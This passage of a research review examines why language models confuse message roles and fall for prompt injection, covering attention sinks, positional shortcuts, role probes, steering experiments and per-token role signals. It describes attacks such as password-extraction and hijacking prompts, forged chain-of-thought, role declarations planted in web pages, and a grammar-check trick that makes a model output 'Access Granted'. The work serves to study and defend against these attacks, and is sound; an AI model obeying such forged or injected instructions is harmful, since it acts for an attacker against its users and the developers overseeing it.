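For sinks to explain role confusion, role markers must act as sinks, their hidden states must encode the role, and changing the sink must change how the model treats text from different roles. Researchers have measured how much attention markers receive in a few models, but have tested only indirectly whether the markers' states encode the role. Experiments that change sinks have mostly measured prediction error or test scores, which don't show how a model treats text from different roles.

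The attention measurements mostly count against the sink explanation. In the small ChatML sample, only the system marker at the start was a strong sink, and the two template tokens that acted as sinks in the distilled DeepSeek model had small value vectors. None of these measurements covers tool markers, which matter most for prompt injection.

There is even less evidence that a marker's state carries the role. When Zhan and colleagues replaced that state in Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 with a vector that doesn't specify a speaker, nearly all of the marker's effect remained. To identify the speaker, an attention head in these models would have to attend to the ordinary word that names the role.

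Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a two-layer transformer can identify the speaker by finding the latest reserved marker and reading the role name after it. They trained a toy model of that size to see whether it would learn this method. The tokens in user, assistant and tool messages came from a different distribution for each role, and the correct reply depended on who had sent the previous message.

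The toy model was pretrained mostly on text without separators, then trained on conversations with reserved markers. After this, it attended almost entirely to nearby message content and treated a tool message made of user-like tokens as a user message. Further training against such messages shifted its attention to the role names and made it resist imitated content. But it couldn't distinguish real markers from imitations made of ordinary tokens, so forged message boundaries now fooled it.

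In this toy model, attention to role names grew when the model began to use them, whereas an idle sink attracts attention without contributing content. Both kinds of role confusion arose because the model relied on a cue that an attacker could forge, so a sink isn't needed to explain them. The evidence comes from attention patterns in a very small network, so it shows what training can produce but not whether the same thing happens in a commercial model.

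In the image generator Qwen-Image, one set of tokens can meet all three conditions for a different kind of information. Li and colleagues found that the model's template tokens are sinks and help preserve the identity of the object in the picture. On short prompts, the marker that closes the user's message received more attention than any other text token in 54% of step, layer and head combinations. On average, each template token received 6.4 times as much attention as a prompt word, and 7.2 times as much when prompts were about ten times longer. A chat model could in principle keep a speaker's role in the same way, but these experiments concern objects in pictures.

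Sinks with massive activations could also cause role confusion in the opposite way, by leaving markers with too little information to identify the speaker, but the user and assistant markers in the ChatML sample weren't strong sinks. Role scores hardly changed when Ye and colleagues removed every marker from a conversation. A model can therefore assign roles, rightly or wrongly, without any markers where sinks could form.

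### Interventions that measure safety or obedience

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, changed attention to sinks and measured safety. They studied companies that fine-tune a safety-trained model on a customer's data, some of which may be harmful. For each head $h$, they measured the average attention $\alpha_h$ that other tokens place on the sink token. They then compared harmful requests followed by harmful answers with harmful requests followed by refusals:

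$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

They call $d_h$ the sink divergence. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty for every head in which it was positive:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \max(0, d_h)$$

Here $H$ is the set of all heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main test, the customer's data had 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 27.6% of new harmful requests. The penalty reduced this to 8.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best rival defence. Accuracy on the customer's task, school mathematics, rose from 64.7% to 68.5%. The rate of unsafe responses fell from 27.3% to 8.2% in Gemma2-9B and from 27.3% to 11.3% in Qwen2.5-14B.

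The penalty clearly caused the improvement in Llama, since raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 lowered the share of unsafe responses from 25.0% to 10.7%. The sink's role is less clear, because the penalty uses harmful answers and refusals that ordinary fine-tuning does not use, and it can change any weight that influences attention. The penalty also reduced unsafe responses from 15.1% to 5.5% when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, so it must do more than stop the model from learning harmful examples. Isolating the sink's contribution would require applying the same penalty to attention on another token.

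Liu and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence. First, under one rival defence, the number of heads with positive divergence rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the data rose from zero to half. This is a small shift and a correlation. Second, they switched off heads of each kind. They report in a heading and a figure caption that switching off heads with positive divergence made the model safer, but they report the opposite in the text. Switching off a head also removes everything else it does. The whole study measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whose instructions it follows.

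The reverse limitation applies to *How Language Models Choose Sides*, in which Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) changed whose instructions a model follows but not its attention sinks. They gave Llama-3.1-8B opposing instructions in the system and user messages, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain text. Across four such conflicts, the model followed the system message in 13% of its coherent replies. They then trained a linear probe for each conflict to predict which message the model would follow. Adding the average of the four probe directions to the residual stream at layer 12 raised that share to 53%.

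A direction that separated the two outcomes better raised the compliance rate only to 16%, so a successful probe doesn't guarantee control over behaviour. The averaged direction does give causal control, at least in one model and on four conflicts about form. Measuring the same compliance rate after changing the sinks would directly test the missing part of the sink explanation.

### Four possible causes of sensitivity to position

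The causal mask, the positional encoding, the sink at the first token, and regularities in the training data can each make a model follow an instruction more or less closely depending on where it appears. These causes can act together, but changing each one should have a different effect.

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, explains the effect of the mask by treating tokens as points in a network with arrows from earlier to later ones. Every later token can draw on the first token, both directly and through the tokens in between. No token can draw on the last one in this way, because nothing comes after it. Lee calls this a "runway problem", since early tokens have more opportunities than late ones to pass on and refine their information.

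The underlying theory comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. If $A^{(t)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $t$, the share of token $i$'s content that traces back to token $j$ after $T$ layers is

$$P_{ij} = \left(A^{(T)} \cdots A^{(2)} A^{(1)}\right)_{ij}$$

In this example, each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens visible to it. The middle column below gives the shares of the third token's content that come from tokens 1, 2 and 3. The right-hand column gives the same shares when each token also keeps half of its own state at every layer, which roughly approximates the residual stream.

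| Layers | Attention alone | Keeping half of the token's own state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

With attention alone, the first token soon dominates, even when no token attends to it more than to others. Wu and colleagues proved that, if the weights stay within certain bounds, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added, while the shares of all other tokens shrink exponentially. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't prevent it.

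Real transformers don't collapse onto the first token in this way. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the residual stream is included, whether collapse occurs depends on how much mixing builds up across the layers. At realistic depths, the mask, the residual stream and the positional encoding often produce a U-shaped profile, in which the beginning and end have more influence than the middle. The right-hand column already has this shape after three layers. The U shape fits the known tendency of models to overlook information in the middle of a long text.

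Positional encoding usually favours nearby tokens. One simple scheme subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from the attention score. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, a token 20 places back gets about 14% of the weight of an equally relevant current token. Rotary encoding, which many current models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, greater depth strengthened the bias towards early tokens, and these encodings partly offset it.

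The example above contains no sink, so it doesn't show how a first-token sink affects instructions. The formula also counts only attention weights, whereas a sink's value vector is usually short and adds little to the output. Heavy attention to the first token takes weight away from all the others, including an early system instruction, so it can't directly strengthen that instruction. The sink could still help a model locate text. With rotary encoding, the match between a query and the first token's key changes with distance, so a head could use that token to estimate how far into the input the query is.

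System messages come first in almost every training conversation, so an early position predicts authority about as well as the system marker does. The causal mask and positional encoding can make early text influential, but a model can learn to treat that text as system text only through training.

### Two shortcuts in models tuned to separate roles

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples without attacks and showed how readily the models learn such a regularity. In every example, the system message contained one of 50 instructions and the user's message contained data for that instruction. GPT-4 had worded the data so that it could also be read as a request.

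In the tests, the system message contained instructions to check a password. The attacks came from online games in which players try to defeat such checks. Three of the four test sets contain attempts to extract the system message, and the fourth contains attempts to make the model grant access. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct resisted the attacks before tuning and after several kinds of tuning.

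| Test set | Before | Basic tuning | Marker vectors also trained | Position gap | Swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4% | 33% | 35% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4% | 33% | 32% | 37% | 72% |

The failures after basic tuning revealed the task-type shortcut. In one, the user asked the model to check the grammar of "Access Granted" and, if it was correct, to output only that sentence. The model did so, which granted access. It followed the user's request because grammar checks resembled the system tasks in its training data. Adding examples with the system and user contents swapped largely removed this shortcut.

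The team then found that the tuned model also relied on how close text was to the start of the input. They put harmless general sentences, beginning with "You are an AI assistant", before the password instruction in the system message. This made the model much more vulnerable, while similar sentences after the instruction had a much smaller effect. In a simplified test, the user's text was designed to make the reply begin with a particular word instead of "Yes" or "No". Accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% with the first insertion and kept falling gradually as the team added more sentences.

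Those sentences have meaning, so the model might have mistaken them for the real task. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted "empty" tokens such as line breaks instead. In another version, they changed only the position ids, the numbers from which the model computes its positional encoding, so that the instruction appeared to be further from the start. In both cases, the instruction's effect gradually weakened as the distance grew.

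Changing the position ids doesn't alter the words, the markers or the causal mask, so the mask can't explain that result, which must depend on the positional encoding. The encoding supplied the information about distance, and the model learned how to interpret it from the training data. After training on additional examples with filler before the main instruction, the model relied less on closeness to the start.

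Wang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may be especially good at marking initial tokens because of mechanisms such as attention sinks, but they didn't measure or change any sinks, so this is a guess. The position-id result can't rule this out, since moving the instruction also changes its apparent distance from the first token. Repeating the fine-tuning on a model whose gates have removed most of its sinks would show whether the shortcut depends on them.

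### A gap in the position ids

Wang and colleagues tried to make the boundary between roles easier to detect, instead of removing shortcuts one at a time. If the last system token has position id $k$, the first user token would normally have id $k+1$. They gave it $k+1+d$ instead and numbered later tokens from there, so the order within each role stayed the same. A gap of 512 worked best in validation for Llama, and 256 for Gemma-2-9b.

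The gains were uneven. With the original training data, the gap nearly doubled Llama's resistance on TensorTrust Extraction, but it barely helped against hijacking and slightly lowered one score. In Gemma, it raised those two TensorTrust scores from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%, while the other two scores were already at 99% and 100%. In Llama, swapped training examples helped more than the gap on both TensorTrust sets. The gap helped more clearly against the other shortcut. When filler came before the instruction, models with a gap resisted attacks better than all the alternatives. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks fell only from 98% to 96% or 97%.

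Training the vectors of the role markers hardly helped, which is further evidence that a stronger marker isn't enough. A gap in the position ids affects the attention scores between every user token and every system token, whereas a marker's information has to be passed on to other tokens. The serving software sets the position ids, so an attacker can't create a gap by writing text. But the method still makes position a cue to the role, replacing an unreliable cue with a reliable one. The tests also cover only one boundary between two roles, whereas a conversation with dozens of tool outputs would need many.

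### Why long system prompts may lose force

The same association between early text and system text appears inside gpt-oss-20b, which Wang and colleagues didn't train. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations and shuffled the turns, so neither markers nor the usual order identified the early text as a system message. The earliest tokens still scored close to 100% Systemness, and the score fell almost steadily with position. When the team inserted a correctly marked system prompt at token 100, it scored only about 5%, no higher than the unmarked text just before it.

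Because the probes' training data didn't link position to role, Ye and colleagues conclude that position affects Systemness as style affects the other roles. They use this to explain Qin and colleagues' earlier observation that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. If later parts of a long prompt no longer register as system text, the model may give them no more weight than the user's words.

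This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because the inserted system prompt was short and its position varied. A long system prompt has a system marker at the start and continuous text after it, much like the 1,024-token passages in which the probes detected a system marker's effect. Position alone therefore can't determine Systemness, and the decline may be slower in a real long prompt than in a shuffled conversation. Measuring Systemness throughout real prompts of different lengths, and how well the model obeys instructions at each point, would settle this.

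The result also comes from a single model, and it doesn't identify the cause of the decline, because the experiment didn't change the mask, the encoding, or the sinks. But the decline is associated specifically with the system role, which suggests that it comes from training, where the system message nearly always came first.

### Order within and across messages

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested position more widely, using 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. Most models ran both with and without reasoning, giving 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The team wrote incompatible instructions, such as different naming styles for the same data field, and kept the wording fixed while changing how the instructions reached the model.

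When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models obeyed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies where they obeyed either. When each line had its own message, they obeyed the first in only 23% to 63% of such replies, and the later line had a clear advantage in 16 of the 26 combinations. Qwen 3 models strongly favoured the later message, while gpt-oss was almost evenly split.

The mask, the encoding and the first-token sink are nearly the same in both layouts, so a general advantage for early tokens can't explain this change. The single-message layout also put both lines directly beside the task, which may account for some of the difference. Most likely, models learned different rules for order within a message and between messages. In a conversation, a later request often replaces an earlier one, and under the 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction should override an earlier one of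 equal rank.

The boundary effect also complicates a result from Balp-Straffon and colleagues. They compared how often models followed a system instruction over a conflicting user instruction with how often they followed the first instruction when both were in one user message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction 29 percentage points less often than the single-message result predicted, and they describe the model as "anti-hierarchy". But putting both instructions in one message removes the message boundary as well as the difference in roles. In Laddha and colleagues' models, removing the boundary alone made the models follow the first line much more often, so Llama's apparent bias against system messages may partly be a preference for later messages. Gemma-4-31B followed the system instruction 45 points more often than predicted, which a preference for later messages can't explain.

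Some of the effect comes from the role itself. In tasks where models chose a tool or a place to write a file, Laddha and colleagues put the same labelled policy first in the input, either in the real system (or developer) message or in a user message. Models followed it less often when it was in the system message in all 26 combinations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. A sink at the first token would be available in both layouts, and neither layout gives the policy a better position.

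### How much sinks explain

On current evidence, attention sinks are a poor explanation of role confusion. The confusion persists without markers, and the markers that separate speakers within a conversation don't appear to be strong sinks. Sinks may still influence which heads respond to a role. Liu and colleagues show that a penalty defined using sinks can make a model safer, but this isn't evidence that models use sinks to identify who is speaking.

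The best-supported explanation for sensitivity to position is that models learn regularities from their training data and detect them partly through the positional encoding. The causal mask probably gives early text a further advantage, but the size of that advantage in a trained chat model is unknown. A sink at the first token could help a model measure distance from the start, so sinks are a more plausible part of the explanation for sensitivity to position than for role confusion. However, no experiment discussed by Wang and colleagues or Ye and colleagues separates the sink's contribution from that of the positional encoding.

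## Whether models hold a robust representation of who is speaking

Attention sinks probably don't carry information about who is speaking, and role probes suggest that models infer the speaker more from style than from the markers. A model could still represent the marked role correctly somewhere the probes don't read. A robust representation of the speaker would have to track the true source of a text even when style, position and stated authorship suggest a different one. Later computation would also have to use it, so that changing the representation would change whose instructions the model follows.

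The "true source" of a text can mean the role the software assigned to it or the author who wrote it, and the two can differ. The instruction hierarchy depends on the assigned role. A model could identify that role without recognising the author, or the reverse.

### What a role probe can miss

As a simplification, suppose that a token's hidden state is the sum of its content $c$, the effect $t_r$ of the marker for role $r$, and the effect $s_q$ of style $q$. A probe that reads along a direction $w$ then gets

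$$w \cdot h = w \cdot c + w \cdot t_r + w \cdot s_q$$

Ye and colleagues trained their probes on the same passages in every role, so only $t_r$ could help the probes tell the roles apart. But that training doesn't force $w \cdot s_q$ to be zero. A user-like style might raise Userness because the model represents the text as the user's, or because the style and the user marker both change a related feature, such as how conversational the text is.

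A probe can also miss part of $t_r$. A linear classifier for five roles compares them along at most four independent directions, out of thousands, and these probes read only the words of a message, not its markers. Probes can also predict the same behavior using very different directions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three standard methods to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system or the user, and reached accuracies of 81%, 92% and 97%. The average cosine similarities between the three directions were only 0.02 to 0.30. A classifier given only the prompt's conflict and phrasing was 80% accurate, so the weakest probe barely improved on it.

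Ye and colleagues defend their assumption of linear directions by pointing out that real markers, imitated style and explicit declarations all activate the same directions, and that the scores predict which attacks succeed. These findings make it unlikely that the scores are an accident of the training data. They are weaker evidence that the markers' own signal has been lost, because a measurement can predict behaviour well and still be incomplete.

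### Whether role confusion causes obedience

Another objection is that the scores only correlate with obedience. Mogford tried to settle this on gpt-oss-20b with CoT Forgery, an attack by Ye and colleagues that adds invented reasoning in the model's own style to a harmful request. Rewording the forged reasoning with another model, without changing its argument, cut the attack's success from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style matters, but rewording changes much besides the role score.

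Mogford therefore left the text unchanged and steered the hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction for 16 harmful requests. The success rate did not change. But a direction built to change compliance also had little effect, lowering the success rate from 75% to 62% at most, so the method was too weak to test whether the reasoning direction affects compliance. Next, Mogford transplanted the hidden states of the reworded text into the run with the original forgery. The success rate dropped from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much.

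Two other observations led Mogford to suspect that the probe measures only a correlate of the cause. About 95% of the difference between the forged and reworded texts lay outside the probe's role directions, and the probe's scores no longer predicted success among texts of the same style. Neither observation is decisive, because both come from only 16 requests and one model.

A co-author of the role-probe paper, posting as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of an internal role feature and added that the team's early steering results had not proved robust. Charlescye defended the causal claim with a different argument. In the agent trials, where only the frame around the command varied, obedience can't have caused Userness, because the probe measured the command before the model began its reply. A hidden third factor would have to vary with real role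 markers when the content is fixed, respond to false claims about the role, and influence obedience. Charlescye argued that any such factor is the role itself or a component of it.

The reasoning comes from economics, where researchers who can't control a cause directly look for something that shifts it, called an instrument. The method works only if the instrument affects the outcome solely through that cause. I don't think the frames meet this condition. A frame that attributes the command to the user might raise Userness and, separately, signal that a new turn has begun. The model could also use the frame's attribution directly when it starts its reply, regardless of how it represented the command's own words. The list of conditions doesn't exclude these other routes, because they needn't vary with real role markers. The regression that held the declared role constant does rule out the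 crudest of them, which makes the causal claim plausible but not established.

Later steering on gpt-oss-20b worked better because it didn't rely on the probe's direction. The steering vector was the difference between the model's states for the same command under a user declaration and under a tool declaration. Adding it to the command's tokens raised obedience from almost zero to nearly 80%, much more than random directions did. Role-like states at a command's words can therefore influence obedience. But both declarations were plain text inside a web page, so the result applies to forged roles and doesn't show whether the signal from a real marker has the same effect.

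### The same error under different roles

Behavioural experiments offer evidence that markers matter. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, models more often rejected a false claim from their own reasoning when it was repeated byte for byte under another role than in a baseline that told them to audit the reasoning but did not repeat the claim. The tool used was a calculator. The experiment included only tasks in which the model had at first continued without correcting the error, and a judge model decided whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim.

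The experiments covered nine models and three kinds of task. These are the rates of explicit rejection in seven of the 12 combinations:

| Model and task | Baseline | User | Tool | System, memory tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 80% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
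| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

The claim's style can't explain these differences, because its wording never changed. Repetition can't either, since a second copy inside Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning raised the rate only from 17% to 23%. The most informative comparison is between user and tool messages in Llama-3.3-70B. The model rejected the claim 60% of the time when it came from a user and 3% when it came from a calculator. Both were separate messages from outside, so a message boundary alone would have had the same effect in each case. The role marker might not account for the whole gap, however, because the name "calculator" may have made the claim seem reliable.

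The words in the wrapper clearly matter. With the system role held fixed, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 70% of the time when it was in a memory tag, 50% in a note tag and 30% in a tag with a meaningless name. The meaningless tag did no better than brackets, a prefix or an XML wrapper that named no role (33% to 40%), and a plain user message did barely better than those wrappers (43%). For this model and task, a boundary and a familiar word could account for most of the effect that the title attributes to roles.

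The researchers also planted false claims in tasks that the models had solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim 83% of the time when it was in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3% of the time when it came from outside. One sentence telling the model to treat the memory as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%. The model evidently treats its own reasoning differently from outside text, but a plain-language instruction can override its caution about outside text.

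Explicit rejection is also a narrow measure. With the audit instruction alone, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer in 77% of tasks, and none of the role changes significantly altered that rate. A linear probe on the final layer failed to predict which claims the model would reject, so these experiments reveal little about how it represents the role.

### Recognising the author

Researchers studying self-recognition test whether models can identify their own writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its prediction over many possible next tokens and low when it is confident. They had Llama-3.1-70B read answers to the same 20 questions written by itself and by four other chat models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without a template.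 Placing them in the assistant's turn lowered it further. The base model did not show this pattern on its chat version's answers. When five models read one another's answers, each was most confident on its own.

Style could explain this entirely. A model's own text follows its habits of wording, so it is predictable to that model, and even base models become more confident after predictable text. Asvin G. and Lindsey still found the effect when they asked all the models to write as pirates, but a model can keep some of its own habits of wording even when writing as a pirate.

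Their results on training stages are more relevant to markers. In OLMo-3 32B, the advantage for the model's own text first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only in the assistant's turn. Preference training then extended it to the user's turn and to text without a template. So supervised fine-tuning linked self-recognition to the role marker, and preference training weakened that link.

Models can sometimes also report that someone else wrote the opening of their reply, called a prefill. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and supplied an opening about haggis. Across five such topics, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that its answer contained a prefill. The researchers then replaced the keys and values of the user's question with those from a question that asked about haggis directly. The probability fell below 1% in four topics and to 16% in the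 fifth, even though the answer's text had not changed.

Style can't explain that change. The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, so the model seems to check its answer against a plan stored at the user's question, and to do so only when it has to report on the answer. This is evidence about authorship, but it concerns whether the topic matches the plan, not the role marker.

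Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) separated style from content directly in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They collected trivial preferences that a model stated consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters, then inserted text arguing for the other option in the assistant's role. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never disowned text it had written. When the insertion was a piece of reasoning, the model returned to its original preference 49% of the time.

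The researchers then had other models reword the insertions without changing the argument. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 in Claude Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 in Claude Haiku 4.5 but had no effect in Gemini 3 Flash, so style explains much of the explicit detection in the Claude models. Rewording hardly changed how often any model returned to its own preference. Models returned more often when the insertion argued against their preference, which multiplied the odds by 6.5 to 32.4. Returning to a preference doesn't require any information about who wrote the text, since a model may just prefer the other answer.

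Results on longer transcripts were even less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own coding sessions but close to chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Part of the apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags that the evaluation software left in some messages. Claude Opus 4.6 classified most of the coding sessions it had completed successfully as not its own.

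Low detection in these tests isn't a failure to represent roles. All the inserted text had correct assistant markers, so a model that identified the speaker entirely by markers would have classified all of it as its own.

### A mark on the model's own messages

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a representation that follows the marker. The researchers placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the hidden states. In 13 of 25 open models, the user and system versions were close together and the assistant version was farther away. The researchers call this difference a self-index. In Qwen3.8-27B, it appeared at all 64 layers for all 75 held-out test texts.

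Seven of the 13 models could also identify their own messages, some only after reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with 77% probability for text in the assistant's role and at most 7% for the same text in another role. None of the 12 models without a self-index could identify their own messages.

To test whether the models use the mark, Li and colleagues found the eight directions per layer along which an assistant message differed most from the same text in a user message. They then replaced the assistant message's values along these directions with those from the user message, leaving everything else unchanged. This edit lowered the rate of "you" to 7% or less in all seven combinations of model and reasoning mode they edited. Editing eight random directions instead changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message as their own, although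 the size of the effect varied widely. Under every edit, the models still answered at least 93% of unrelated questions correctly.

The same edits also affected a game in which the model was never asked who wrote a message. One player chose a secret number for the other to guess, and a message said that its writer was the chooser. If the message was in the assistant's role, the model should invite a guess, and otherwise it should guess. Li and colleagues could run a valid version of the game in five of the seven combinations. In each of the five, at least one edit changed the model's part as predicted, and none changed it in the wrong direction.

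Style can't explain these results, because the text was identical and only the marker differed. The results also support the concern that role probes miss something. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, the edits worked mainly at the tokens that close the message, which Ye and colleagues excluded from their measurements. A model's role scores could therefore be misleading at the words of a message even if the model has more accurate information at the end.

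However, the mark separates the model's own messages from everyone else's, while defending against prompt injection through a web page requires telling the others apart. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between an assistant and a user message kept 99% of its size from the first third of the text to the last. The difference between a user and a system message kept only 50%, not far above the 39% for changing one ordinary word in an earlier sentence. Li and colleagues did not test tool messages. They also held style constant without making it conflict with the marker, so the mark meets the second condition for robustness but only part of the first.

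Studies of finer features have not yet filled this gap. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B when it spoke as the default assistant, played an assigned persona or wrote a story. They read the features at the template tokens before the reply and at the words "you" and "I". In the three layers they examined, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the personas but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. Strengthening certain early features made the model return to speaking as the assistant in the middle of a role-play.

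Danilov and colleagues filtered out features at the template tokens that disappeared when they reworded the instructions, so the remaining features don't just track the prompt's phrasing. But many of them control tone or subject, and a persona differs from the assistant in both, so style is part of what separates the settings. The comparison is also between characters the model plays, and doesn't include the user as a speaker.

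### The experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would apply the edit of Li and colleagues to authority, and to user and tool messages. Researchers would write a command in two styles, one like a user's request and one like a tool's output, and place each version inside real user markers and real tool markers at the same position. On other texts, they would find the few directions along which the markers change the hidden states. If these directions are the orthonormal columns of a matrix $V$, the edit is

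$$h' = h^{\text{tool}} + V V^{\top} \left( h^{\text{user}} - h^{\text{tool}} \right)$$

One edit would give a command in a tool's output the signal of a user marker while keeping the command's wording, style and position the same. The reverse edit would remove that signal from a real user's command. Both edits should include the tokens that close the message as well as its words. Researchers would then count how often the agent obeys.

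Mogford's attempt shows that the experiment needs random directions of equal size, as well as a direction known to change obedience, to confirm that the method has enough power. It also needs a check on commands from other roles, because *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes steering vectors that were meant to make a model favour the system over the user but instead made it follow instructions more readily whatever their role.

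If obedience changed with the edit in both styles, the model would have a usable representation of the marked role, and prompt injection would succeed because style usually outweighs it. A defence could then try to strengthen that representation. If obedience depended on the style instead, even though the control direction worked, the marker's signal would be present but would not affect obedience, and developers would have to train the model to use it.

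## Whether marking the role on every token reduces role confusion

The software that assembles a prompt assigns a role to every token, but a chat template marks these roles only at the boundaries between messages. Several teams have changed models so that each token has its own role signal. An attacker who controls only text can't forge this signal, just as they can't forge a gap in the position ids.

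Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that boundary signals probably fade in long inputs. The evidence for fading is thin, since Ye and colleagues trained role probes that detected a marker's effect in passages of 1,024 tokens. But a signal on every token could still help, because it would compete with style at the words where style has its effect.

Marking the role on every token should reduce role confusion if models rely on style because it is the strongest cue they have to a word's role, and the marking is a stronger one. It should change little if behaviour depends on the template tokens alone. If attention sinks are only a by-product of the architecture, the marking should work without altering them.

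### Adding a role vector to each token

Wu and colleagues add a learned vector for the role to the usual vector for the token:

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token and $h_m$ is its role: system, user, outside data or model output. The role vectors, called instructional segment embeddings, are trained with the rest of the model. Four roles add only 16,384 parameters if each vector has 4,096 numbers. The word "send" therefore enters the first layer as a different vector in a user's message than in a web page.

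The team fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 50,000 instruction examples and compared role vectors with reserved delimiters. When the training data contained no attacks, the model resisted 66% of injected commands with role vectors and 51% with delimiters. Its scores on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges ordinary replies, were nearly the same (72.1% against 72.7%).

When the training data included attacks, the versions with and without role vectors both resisted over 99% of similar attacks. On attacks with a different layout, role vectors raised resistance from 83% to 90%. Training on attacks therefore provided most of the protection, and role vectors helped mainly against less familiar attacks.

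Later designs build on this method. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second learned vector per role, so the adjustment can vary between tokens. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* combines segment embeddings with 12 new delimiter tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. Its software derives each token's level from the delimiters, so the two signals always agree, and a gain from combining them can't be credited to either one.

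### Rotating the tokens of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, leave instruction tokens alone and rotate the vectors of data tokens. The rotation is fixed and turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees:

$$R(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \ldots) = (-x_2,\; x_1,\; -x_4,\; x_3, \ldots)$$

Suppose that vectors have two coordinates, with "delete" at (3, 1) and "report" at (1, 2). In data, a 90-degree rotation moves "delete" to (−1, 3) and "report" to (−2, 1). The dot product of the two words is 5 before and after, so the rotation preserves their relation to each other. But the dot product of "delete" with its own rotated version is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so the two versions are at right angles. Adding a role vector of (0, 1) would instead move "delete" to (3, 2), which points in almost the same direction as the original (cosine similarity 0.96).

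The team fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instruction data that contained no attacks. The comparison models had special tokens around the instruction and the data, and a prompt explaining which was which.

The main benchmark, SEP, has 9,160 tasks. Each adds an unrelated question, once to the instruction and once to the data. A model should answer it only in the instruction. Of $N$ tasks, let $N_I$ be those in which the model answers the question from the instruction, and $N_{I \setminus D}$ those of them in which it doesn't also answer it from the data. Utility $U$ and separation $S$ are then

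$$U = \frac{N_I}{N}, \qquad S = \frac{N_{I \setminus D}}{N_I}$$

A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions from the instruction, and 150 of those also from the data, has a utility of 60% and a separation of 75%. These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Separation, markers | Separation, role vectors | Separation, rotation | Utility, markers | Utility, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
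| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

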